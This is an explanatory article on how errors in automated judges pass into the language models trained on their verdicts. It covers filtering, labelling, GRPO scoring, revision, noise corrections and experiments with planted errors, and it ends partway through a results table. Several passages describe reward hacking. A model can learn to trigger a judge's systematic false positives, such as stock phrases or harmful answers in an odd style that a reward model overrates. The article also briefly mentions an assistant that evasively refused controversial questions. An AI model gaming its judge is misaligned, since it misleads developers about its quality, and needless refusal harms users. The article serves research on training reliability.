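# How errors in automated judges pass into the models they train

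## Where automated judges act in training, and the kinds of error they make

An automated judge is any program whose verdict on a piece of text affects what a language model learns in training. Some judges are small classifiers that sort web pages by quality, and some are rule-based checkers that compare an answer with an answer key. Others are large language models (LLMs) that grade conversations or computer programs, or criticise and rewrite them. Developers rely on judges because people cannot read trillions of words of training text or grade every answer a model writes in training. All judges make mistakes, and the model trained on their verdicts may pick up those mistakes, lose them or enlarge them. Which of these happens depends on the kind of mistake and on where in training the judge acts.

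### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The largest stage of its training is pretraining, in which developers run an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, through the network. After each batch, they adjust the network so that it would have predicted that batch a little better. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large model that had only been pretrained continued an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then produced stray scraps of web text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

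In fine-tuning, the next stage, developers train the network further on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, and it learns to answer in the same way. Many then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question to favour the better one. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers instead of imitating supplied ones. A judge scores these answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

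Automated judges act in training stages of very different sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which used automated judges in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, while reinforcement learning for the version that reasons step by step used about 105,000 questions and tasks.

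### What each verdict changes

A judge can discard text, label it, score it or rewrite it. A blind spot is a kind of input or output on which a judge consistently errs in one direction. To see how the four actions differ, suppose a judge marks down informal dialect regardless of how sound the content is.

Most discarding of data happens before pretraining. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, repetition and similar problems, along with a classifier that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored the quality of each remaining document. It had been trained with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web text as examples of bad text. The team grouped the documents by topic, ranked them by score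 within each topic, and used the ranking to set how often each would appear in training. In one example, the bottom 40% is discarded and the top 5% appears seven times.

A filter thus changes the text a model trains on. A judge with the dialect blind spot ranks pages in dialect lower. The filter then removes some of them and keeps fewer copies of others, so the model may end up worse at both reading and writing the dialect. The model does not learn that dialect is bad, because the data contains no sign of the missing pages.

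Labelling keeps the text but changes what the model associates with it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with an automated scorer in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their program put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, as the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains. Users of the trained model prompt it with the good marker and block it from producing the bad one. None of the four other training objectives compared beat this one at both avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. A labeller with the dialect blind spot would mark dialect as "bad", along with insults and leaked personal details. The model would still learn the dialect, perhaps as well as ever, but would write it mainly after the bad marker, which users block. The 24 topic labels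 in Olmo 3, by contrast, were used only to decide how much text on each topic to include, so they acted as part of the filter.

Scoring applies to answers written by the model being trained. The score may come from a checker, a reward model (a network trained on comparisons between answers to give each one a number), or a general language model instructed to grade. Such an LLM judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Olmo 3's training used a rule-based checker for mathematics and test cases for code. For general conversation, about a fifth of the tasks, an LLM judge gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one existed.

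Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way to train a model on such scores. The model writes several answers to one question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts answers A and B, which score 1 each, and rejects C and D, which score 0. The average is one half, so training makes A and B more likely when the question comes up again, and C and D less likely. If B is actually wrong and C is right, training still reinforces B as strongly as A and makes C less likely along with D. If the judge had accepted all four, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group, which is why Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups. Leniency or harshness towards a whole group therefore cancels out, and only score differences within the group affect training.

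A score therefore selects among answers the model already gives. *DeepSeekMath* provides limited evidence of this, from one model on two sets of mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the most frequent of the model's sampled answers was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one of the samples was right did not rise. If a model writes four correct answers, two of them in dialect, and a judge with the dialect blind spot rejects those two, training makes dialect less likely even though no answer was wrong. If the model never writes dialect on such questions, the judge has no dialect answers to reject. Many versions of GRPO, including the original, add a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the model it started from. The penalty limits how much the judge's scores can change the model, whether those scores are right or wrong. Ettinger and colleagues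 left it out.

Revision affects training more directly than selection does, because it puts the judge's own words into the training text. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure developed at Anthropic. A model answers a prompt that invites harm, then criticises and rewrites its answer several times, each time using a principle picked at random from a short written list. The final versions are then used to fine-tune a model. In one example, an answer that recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi becomes one that calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it. A reviser can introduce wording, facts or mistakes that the trained model would never have produced, though there is less scope for this when the critic and the trained model share an origin, as they do here. A reviser with the dialect blind spot would turn dialect answers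 into standard English, and the trained model would imitate the result, including any loss of meaning.

When a critic reports an error that isn't there, it also triggers a rewrite of an output that was fine. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, found that automatically revising outputs in response to unreliable criticism can make them worse. The finding concerns revision, not training, but it matters for training when developers fine-tune a model on the revised outputs.

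### Kinds of error

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts or rewards an output that is wrong or bad, and a false negative when it rejects one that is right or good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives examples of both: a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and some LLM judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. On one benchmark of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker in the survey had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while an LLM judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. This pattern has exceptions, such as a reward model for mathematics that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. Researchers often combine the two rates into Youden's J, the rate at which a judge accepts right answers minus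 the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

Two judges with the same error rates can make different kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the input or output, such as topic, wording or format. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference matters for training. The model can change the rate of systematic errors by learning to produce or avoid the property they depend on, but nothing it does can change the rate of random errors.

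The dangerous errors are the exploitable ones, systematic false positives that the trained model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the model must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The dialect blind spot, as described so far, produces false negatives, which the model can avoid by no longer writing in dialect. But a judge that marks down dialect may also accept wrong answers because they are written in polished formal prose, and a model could learn to exploit that.

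When a model exploits a judge's errors, the judge reward, which is the score the judge gives, diverges from the true reward, which is the score an error-free judge would give. Raising the judge reward without raising the true reward is reward hacking. The gap between them is hard to measure in practice, because a developer with an error-free judge would have used it for training. Egashira and colleagues therefore worked with arithmetic problems, where a program can compute the right answer. For open-ended text, the true reward also depends on what the developer wants. Someone building a tool for drafting legal letters might want dialect marked down, and a judge that did so would not be in error for that purpose. Gupta and Joshi similarly point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the developer meant to reward valid reasoning.

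### Why judges replaced human graders

The most obvious reason to replace human labels with a language model's is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs roughly one to ten dollars and a language model's less than a cent. Bai and colleagues also wanted training goals that were easier to inspect and change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically took tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and assess their combined effect, and changing the goal meant collecting new ones. They instead used a list of about ten principles, which is short enough to read and quick to change. They also hoped that AI supervision could keep up as models surpassed people at some tasks, though they conceded that it might obscure how decisions are made. They replaced only the human labels for harmlessness and kept those for helpfulness.

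Human graders pass on errors too. In the team's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Automation changes the mix of errors. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias. This is a rule of thumb, and the crowdworkers' preference for evasion shows that human data can be biased too. Still, preferences vary across a large group of graders, whereas a single automated judge applies the same ones to every answer it scores.

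### What can become of an error

A judge's error washes out if the trained model turns out about the same as it would have with an error-free judge. The error persists if the model shows it to about the same degree as the judge, and grows if the model shows it more often or in a wider range of cases than the judge.

A judge's small bias can grow over repeated rounds of training. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of a model's answers are in dialect, that all its answers are equally good, and that the judge accepts every answer in standard English but only 80% of those in dialect. One round of selection leaves 40 dialect answers for every 50 standard ones, so the share of dialect falls from 50% to 44%. This first drop simply reflects the judge's bias, but in reinforcement learning the updated model then writes new answers and the judge selects again, which compounds the effect. After ten rounds,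 dialect makes up less than 10% of the answers, although the judge would still accept 80% of them. If the judge had instead rejected one answer in five at random, the share of dialect would have stayed at half. Real training methods do not follow this arithmetic exactly, and a KL penalty or a short run would stop the decline early.

Errors can also grow without repetition. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that an LLM judge's mistakes about single answers mostly did not spread to other questions. Its doubt about a whole kind of question did spread to new ones, and could become stronger in the trained model than in the judge.

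Egashira and colleagues classify training runs by a different measure, the course of the true reward. In a delayed run, the true reward lags behind that of training with an error-free judge but ends at a similar level; in a plateau, it rises and then stalls below that level; in a collapse, it eventually falls. A delay means that the errors have little effect on the final average, but the average can hide specific failures. A model that had entirely stopped using one dialect would still show a good true reward on any test where few questions called for that dialect.

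## What theory predicts about random and systematic errors

Mathematical models of training help explain why some of a judge's errors only delay learning while others change what the trained model ends up doing. Most of these models reduce training to a single question with a few possible answers.

### Why random errors average out

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are random, meaning that only correctness affects its verdicts. Right answers then score 0.5 higher than wrong ones on average, but chance can hide the difference in a small sample. With four right and four wrong answers, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the wrong answers occasionally score higher. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is about 0.06, and the right answers almost always score higher. The judge still errs as often, but its errors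 lower the average score of every kind of right answer equally, so they do not change which answers rank higher.

A bias shared by a group of answers stays the same size however many are sampled. If a judge accepts 80% of most right answers but only 60% of those written in dialect, the dialect answers score 0.2 lower on average, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. Training responds to the gap as it would to a real difference in quality.

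Research on image classifiers in 2017 found a similar tolerance for random errors. Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can memorise random labels, so they can learn every error in their training data. But Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy even after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Correct labels push a network in a consistent direction, while the pushes from random labels largely cancel out.

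The comparison with reinforcement learning is imperfect. There, the model keeps writing new answers, so it has fewer fixed errors to memorise, but it can also change which answers the judge scores. Errors can also be random across questions but constant within each question. For example, a wrong entry in an answer key misleads the model in the same way every time that question comes up, however many answers it samples.

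### Youden's J and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how random errors affect training with GRPO, the method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question. Take one question, which the model answers wrongly with probability p, and a judge that gives each answer a 1 or a 0. Write FN for the judge's false negative rate and FP for its false positive rate. A right answer scores 1 − FN on average and a wrong one scores FP, so the difference between them is

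J = 1 − FN − FP.

This is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. On the mathematics benchmark mentioned earlier, the LLM judge had a J of about 0.5 and the rule-based checker about 0.9.

After subtracting the group's average from each score, GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, which gives the answer's advantage. Subtracting the same average from every score leaves the difference between right and wrong answers at J, and the division turns it into J/σ. To find σ, let q be the share of all answers that the judge accepts:

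q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p × FP, and σ = √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose half the model's answers are wrong, and the judge has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 30%. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The average score is 0.55, and σ is about 0.50. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.90, and each rejected one about −1.11. The average advantage is about 0.50 for right answers and −0.50 for wrong ones, so the gap is about 1.0, which matches J/σ. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 2.0.

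The final step is to turn this gap into a speed of learning. Rad and colleagues found that the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²,

where η is the learning rate, a setting for how far each update moves the model. The factor p(1 − p) enters once because the model needs samples of both kinds of answer to compare, and again because probabilities close to 0 or 1 are hard to move. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts by chance. A model that never gets the question right is stuck whatever the judge does, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

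In the example J is 0.5, so the model learns, at half the speed it would with a perfect judge. But the speed depends on σ as well as J, and the same judge costs more when the model is mostly right or mostly wrong:

| Share of answers wrong | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with the example judge | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 35% |
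| 1% | 10.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

With a perfect judge, σ shrinks as the model approaches perfection, so dividing by σ magnifies the few remaining differences. A judge that keeps rejecting correct answers prevents this by keeping σ large. Late in training, cutting the remaining errors tenfold multiplies the training time by about ten with such a judge, but by only about three with a perfect one. Rad and colleagues describe the effect as "rate, not fate" because both runs still approach the same end point.

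The formula also implies that two judges with the same J can train a model at different speeds. Take a model that is right 12.8% of the time and a judge with a J of 0.3. The gap is about 1.6 if all the judge's errors are false negatives, but about 0.7 if they are all false positives, because accepting so many wrong answers inflates σ. For a model that is mostly right, false negatives shrink the gap more. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful in an experiment that started at about 12.8% accuracy. They connect the result to the speed of late learning, but under their own late-stage formula judges without false negatives do better, so the effect on σ early in training is a better explanation. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, found false negatives more harmful on simpler arithmetic problems, which may be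 partly because the models were more accurate there.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The prediction that noisy and perfect judges lead to the same end point assumes that training continues indefinitely without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the model stops changing when the push from the judge's scores balances the penalty's pull back towards the starting model. Random errors weaken only the push. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that a noisy judge therefore leaves the model with strictly lower accuracy than a perfect one, but still higher than it started with as long as J is positive.

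The loss in accuracy depends on the weight of the penalty. For a model that starts with half its answers right, their formula with a penalty weight of 2 gives a final accuracy of about 76% under a perfect judge and 63% under the judge from the example. With a weight of 0.1, both figures exceed 99%. If J is negative, the penalty makes the model settle below its starting accuracy instead of losing every right answer, as Rad and colleagues showed. In practice, when the training budget is limited, errors that only slow learning can also lower final accuracy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues still found a gap in accuracy after quadrupling the number of answers sampled per question.

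Errors that depend on content cause a more serious failure. Rad and colleagues assume that all right answers to a question have the same average score. Under that assumption, training with even a perfect judge moves the model towards a single way of solving the question, the one the model used most at the start. If the judge accepts right answers written in dialect less often than other right answers, training favours the others, and the dialect can disappear while J stays positive and accuracy rises towards 100%.

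Systematic false positives can change J during training. Suppose that 2% of the model's answers open with a stock phrase, that all of these are wrong, and that the judge accepts every one. The judge is otherwise the same as in the example, with an overall false positive rate of 30%, so J is still 0.5. But answers with the phrase score 1.0, while right answers average 0.8. If training makes the phrase more common, the false positive rate rises, and J becomes negative once that rate passes 80%. Rad and colleagues' equation gives the direction of learning for the current value of J, but it does not predict how J will change as the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of exploitable errors in GRPO comparable to the one for random errors.

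### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Whether the model takes up the stock phrase depends on how common the phrase is as well as on how well it scores. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for simple reinforcement learning without GRPO's division by σ. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes on each possible output with a strength equal to

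(the output's current probability) × (its score − the current average score).

An output therefore quickly becomes more common only if it is already common and better than average. Shang and colleagues use this to derive which errors slow the rise of the true reward, which speed it up and which have little effect.

One kind of benign error is a wrong score that is below the average score at the start of training. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the judge gives a worthless answer 0.2 instead of 0. Either score is below average, so training makes the answer less likely. The average only rises during training, so the answer's score stays below it. But if the judge gives the best output a below-average score, the error is harmful because training suppresses that output. An underrated or worthless output can also gain probability if the model represents it much like outputs that score well, because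 training on one also affects the other.

Errors on outputs the model almost never produces are usually benign too, because a wrong score's effect on training is multiplied by the output's low probability. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* about wrong entries in an answer key, which affect training only if the model can produce answers that match them. However, Shang and colleagues can prove an error harmless only if the output's probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so their theorem offers little reassurance about a rare trigger in a long run.

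The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad output the top score, which leads to reward hacking. Overrating a bad output can also do harm without giving it the top score, if the output is common. Suppose the best answer to a question has a probability of 1% and scores 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and scores 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.44, and training pushes the mediocre answer up about 26 times as strongly as the best one. The mediocre answer soon displaces the others, including the best answer. By then the best answer is rare and scores only slightly above the average, which is close to 0.8, so training stalls. If the mediocre answer deserved −1, the judge caused the stall by overrating it, even though it never ranked that answer first.

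The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. If the mediocre answer should score 0.8 but the judge gives it −1, the best answer is the only one above average, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time this saves grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero. Their proof assumes a single question, a simplified model and exact knowledge of the average update, which real training has to estimate from samples.

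They also tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, by training it to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could get stuck following only that one under partial credit but learn both under the stricter scheme. Both schemes tended to work when the instructions were about equally hard. In some further runs, partial credit succeeded and the stricter scheme failed, so the model's starting probabilities of following each instruction do not alone determine which scheme works.

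### Why a low average error guarantees little

The theories above take the judge's errors as given, but developers have to infer a reward model's quality from its average error on a set of examples. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a low average error guarantees a good trained model. They measured the trained model by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable, on a scale where 0 is the best possible model and 1 the worst.

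A guarantee exists if the average error is small enough, but the largest error allowed is proportional to the probability of the rarest case in the reward model's training data. Language allows so many possible answers that some must be extremely rare, which makes the required accuracy unattainable.

A reward model can have a low average error and still train another model to give harmful answers. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model whose average error is below 1% of the range of scores. In Fluri and colleagues' example, harmful answers are written in an unusual style, with a cat emoji in place of every space. If these answers make up less than 1% of the data, a reward model could give them all the highest score and still be accepted. A model trained to maximise the reward could then answer every dangerous request in that style. Choosing different data may not help, because if there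 are 100 or more such styles with no answers in common, at least one must make up 1% or less of the data. A penalty for departing from the starting model does not remove the problem either, although the proof then requires the harmful answers to be even rarer in the data.

This worst-case result shows that a reward model can have a low average error and still contain a disastrous flaw, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. It also assumes that the trained model finds the highest-scoring behaviour, however rare that behaviour was at the start. Shang and colleagues' result on improbable outputs suggests less danger in short runs, since gradual training may never reach a rare flaw. The two results also concern different kinds of rarity. A style can be rare in the reward model's training data but common in the answers it later scores, and then neither a low average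 error nor gradual training protects against a flaw in how that style is scored.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a judge's errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted a formula that Natarajan and colleagues had published in 2013 for classifiers trained on noisy labels:

corrected score = (score − FP) / J.

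For the judge with 20% false negatives and 30% false positives, an accepted answer now counts as 1.4 and a rejected one as −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, exactly as under a perfect judge. Individual scores remain unreliable, and become more so as J shrinks. With 40% false negatives and 50% false positives, for example, J is 0.1 and the corrected scores are 5 and −5.

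In standard GRPO this correction has no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or rescaling of the scores. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect judge. They also used a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division, so the correction works directly. When every question shares the same two error rates, the correction multiplies all advantages by 1/J. This restores the strength of the judge's signal relative to the KL penalty but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

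Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false negative rate. One rate can be enough, as the example shows if each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2, the false negative rate, and each rejected one gets −0.8. Right answers then average zero, since 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers average −0.5, which is −J. Training with these weights makes wrong answers less likely and on average leaves right ones alone, and the weights don't depend on the false positive rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

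The correction improved accuracy in tests, though the cause is less certain. El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics with deliberately flipped scores. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%. Training on perfect scores gave 74.3%. With real reward models as judges, the largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5% to 59.2%, and gains on programming problems were at most 1.5 percentage points. In some runs with light noise, the Llama model trained with the correction reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the one trained on perfect scores, which undoing noise cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, meaning that it helps the model generalise, but the stronger push may matter as well.

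One comparison suggests that chance played a part. El Mansouri and colleagues' argument implies that correcting the scores without changing the divisor should make no difference in standard GRPO. Yet with one reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with this correction. If the corrected and uncorrected versions are equivalent, the drop reflects variation between runs, and it is larger than the gains of under three points that the full correction achieved in the same tests.

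Estimating the error rates adds another uncertainty. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training questions and made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A judge may catch these alterations more easily than a model's own mistakes. If so, the estimated false positive rate is too low. Even without this bias, they could estimate J only to within about 20% from their sample.

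Another method, for training on preferences between pairs of answers, doesn't require knowing the error rates. In *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) studied symmetric loss functions, for which the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant. If a fixed share of labels is flipped at random, the same reward function still minimizes the average penalty, as long as fewer than half are flipped. They proved that the resulting reward ranks answers in the right order, which is enough for training to improve the model.

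All these methods adjust verdicts of the same kind in the same way, so they can enlarge an error that depends on content. If the judge in the example rejects every right answer written in dialect, those answers score 0 while wrong answers average 0.3. After El Mansouri and colleagues' correction, the dialect answers score −0.6 and the wrong ones average 0, so the gap doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The stock phrase's lead over right answers also doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

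Few experiments have tested errors that depend on an answer's content, and their results are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on an answer's format, training with Cai and colleagues' second correction produced a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. The same correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody had tested either team's corrections against a false positive that a model could exploit.

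## Experiments that plant known errors in a judge

In most training runs, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a checker that is almost always right, such as a program that computes the answer to a sum, and planting a known error in it. They train a model on the altered verdicts and use the unaltered checker to track the true reward alongside the judge reward. They then compare this run with a second one that uses correct verdicts.

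### Flipping verdicts at random

The simplest planted error flips verdicts at random. Rad and colleagues used such flips to test their theory, training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. After training with correct verdicts, the model solved 20.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. With a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. It learned nothing with a J of zero and got worse with a negative J, as the theory predicts.

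Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the verdicts on a randomly chosen share of questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions scored 1 and every right answer scored 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with correct verdicts, and reached 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped. Training failed only at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information.

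Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems with three tests each and found that flipping verdicts on individual programs did more harm than flipping them for a whole group of programs. Lv and colleagues had flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to do little harm. At a flip rate of 10%, individual flips lowered the model's best score to between 0.85 and 0.86, from 0.90 with correct verdicts, while group flips left it at about 0.89. A second model showed the same pattern, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

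The way advantages are calculated may explain this. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so flipping a fraction p of groups reduces the average push to (1 − 2p) times its correct strength, or 80% when p is 10%. Flipping single answers also creates differences where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group leaves every advantage at zero because the scores remain equal, but flipping one answer gives it an advantage of about −2.6. Such groups become more common as the model improves, so these false differences make up more of what it learns from.

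Plesner and colleagues measured losses of less than one percentage point from whole-group flips at rates up to 20%, about two points at 30%, and a substantial drop at 40%. But they tested on only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also never flipped the part of the score that penalizes answers without a proper code block, so even the noisiest runs could teach the model the right format.

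### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They took mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had apparently got wrong and used its answers as the answer key. Earlier researchers had trained on the same data and found little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were unusable, mostly because they were correct. When they removed those, the model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

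Wrong keys and random flips affect training differently. Randomly flipping 40% of verdicts leaves J at 0.2, so right answers still earn slightly more reward on average. If 40% of the keys are wrong, J can be perfect on the other questions but is always zero or negative on the questions with wrong keys. Random flips also reward all wrong answers equally often, whereas a key taken from the model's own mistakes rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. Faulty test suites for code resemble wrong keys in that they accept the same wrong programs every time, as Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

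The kind of error explains most of the disagreement, but the results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over three points on MATH-500 with half the keys wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped. The two teams trained different models, so the comparison is rough. Zhu and Kang also found damage that single-attempt accuracy doesn't show. When allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training.

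Their second dataset contained human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of the queries. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

Two results don't fit the theory. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answer keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Almost no answer matches a random key, so J is close to zero, and the theory predicts aimless drift rather than a fall. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 dropped to zero at a flip rate of 30%, although J was still 0.4. They attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, but low initial accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B started at only about 5%. Training may be less stable for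 this Llama model. In Plesner and colleagues' runs on Python problems, the model's score peaked at 0.66 and then fell to 0.51 even with correct verdicts.

### Random rewards that improved some models

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when its rewards were random. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

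Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change each token's probability. They thought this limit favours whatever the model already does often, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. In line with this, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have memorised.

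The third explanation is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too little effect to explain the gains, which also appear in models outside the Qwen family. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that neither memorised answers nor the number of wrong answers can fully explain. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random scores, so both were rewarded for the same mistakes. The later version still improved more. With one set of answers, it gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version gained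 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities that almost any training could bring out.

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. One run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Chance drift would produce large swings in both directions, and nobody can identify the runs that happened to improve without a correct checker. The positive averages suggest that chance drift isn't the only cause, but researchers haven't yet agreed on an explanation.

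The dispute weakens the evidence from random flips. If a model improves under almost any reward, a good final score is weak evidence that it learned anything from the judge's verdicts. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using stock phrases such as "We know that", without checking the answer. The model peaked at 70.2% on MATH-500 before its answers grew so long that they hit the length limit. Correct verdicts added less than six points to that peak, so any harm from flipped verdicts would be hard to detect in the scores. The problem is widespread, since Gupta and Joshi found a Qwen model in 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed.

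### Errors that depend on the answer

Egashira and colleagues reduced these risks by generating new arithmetic problems and by including a model from another family. Each problem was a sum of three to six numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. They used a variant of GRPO called DAPO, and two other variants gave similar results.

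The table shows the share of 500 further problems that each model answered correctly on a single attempt. Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
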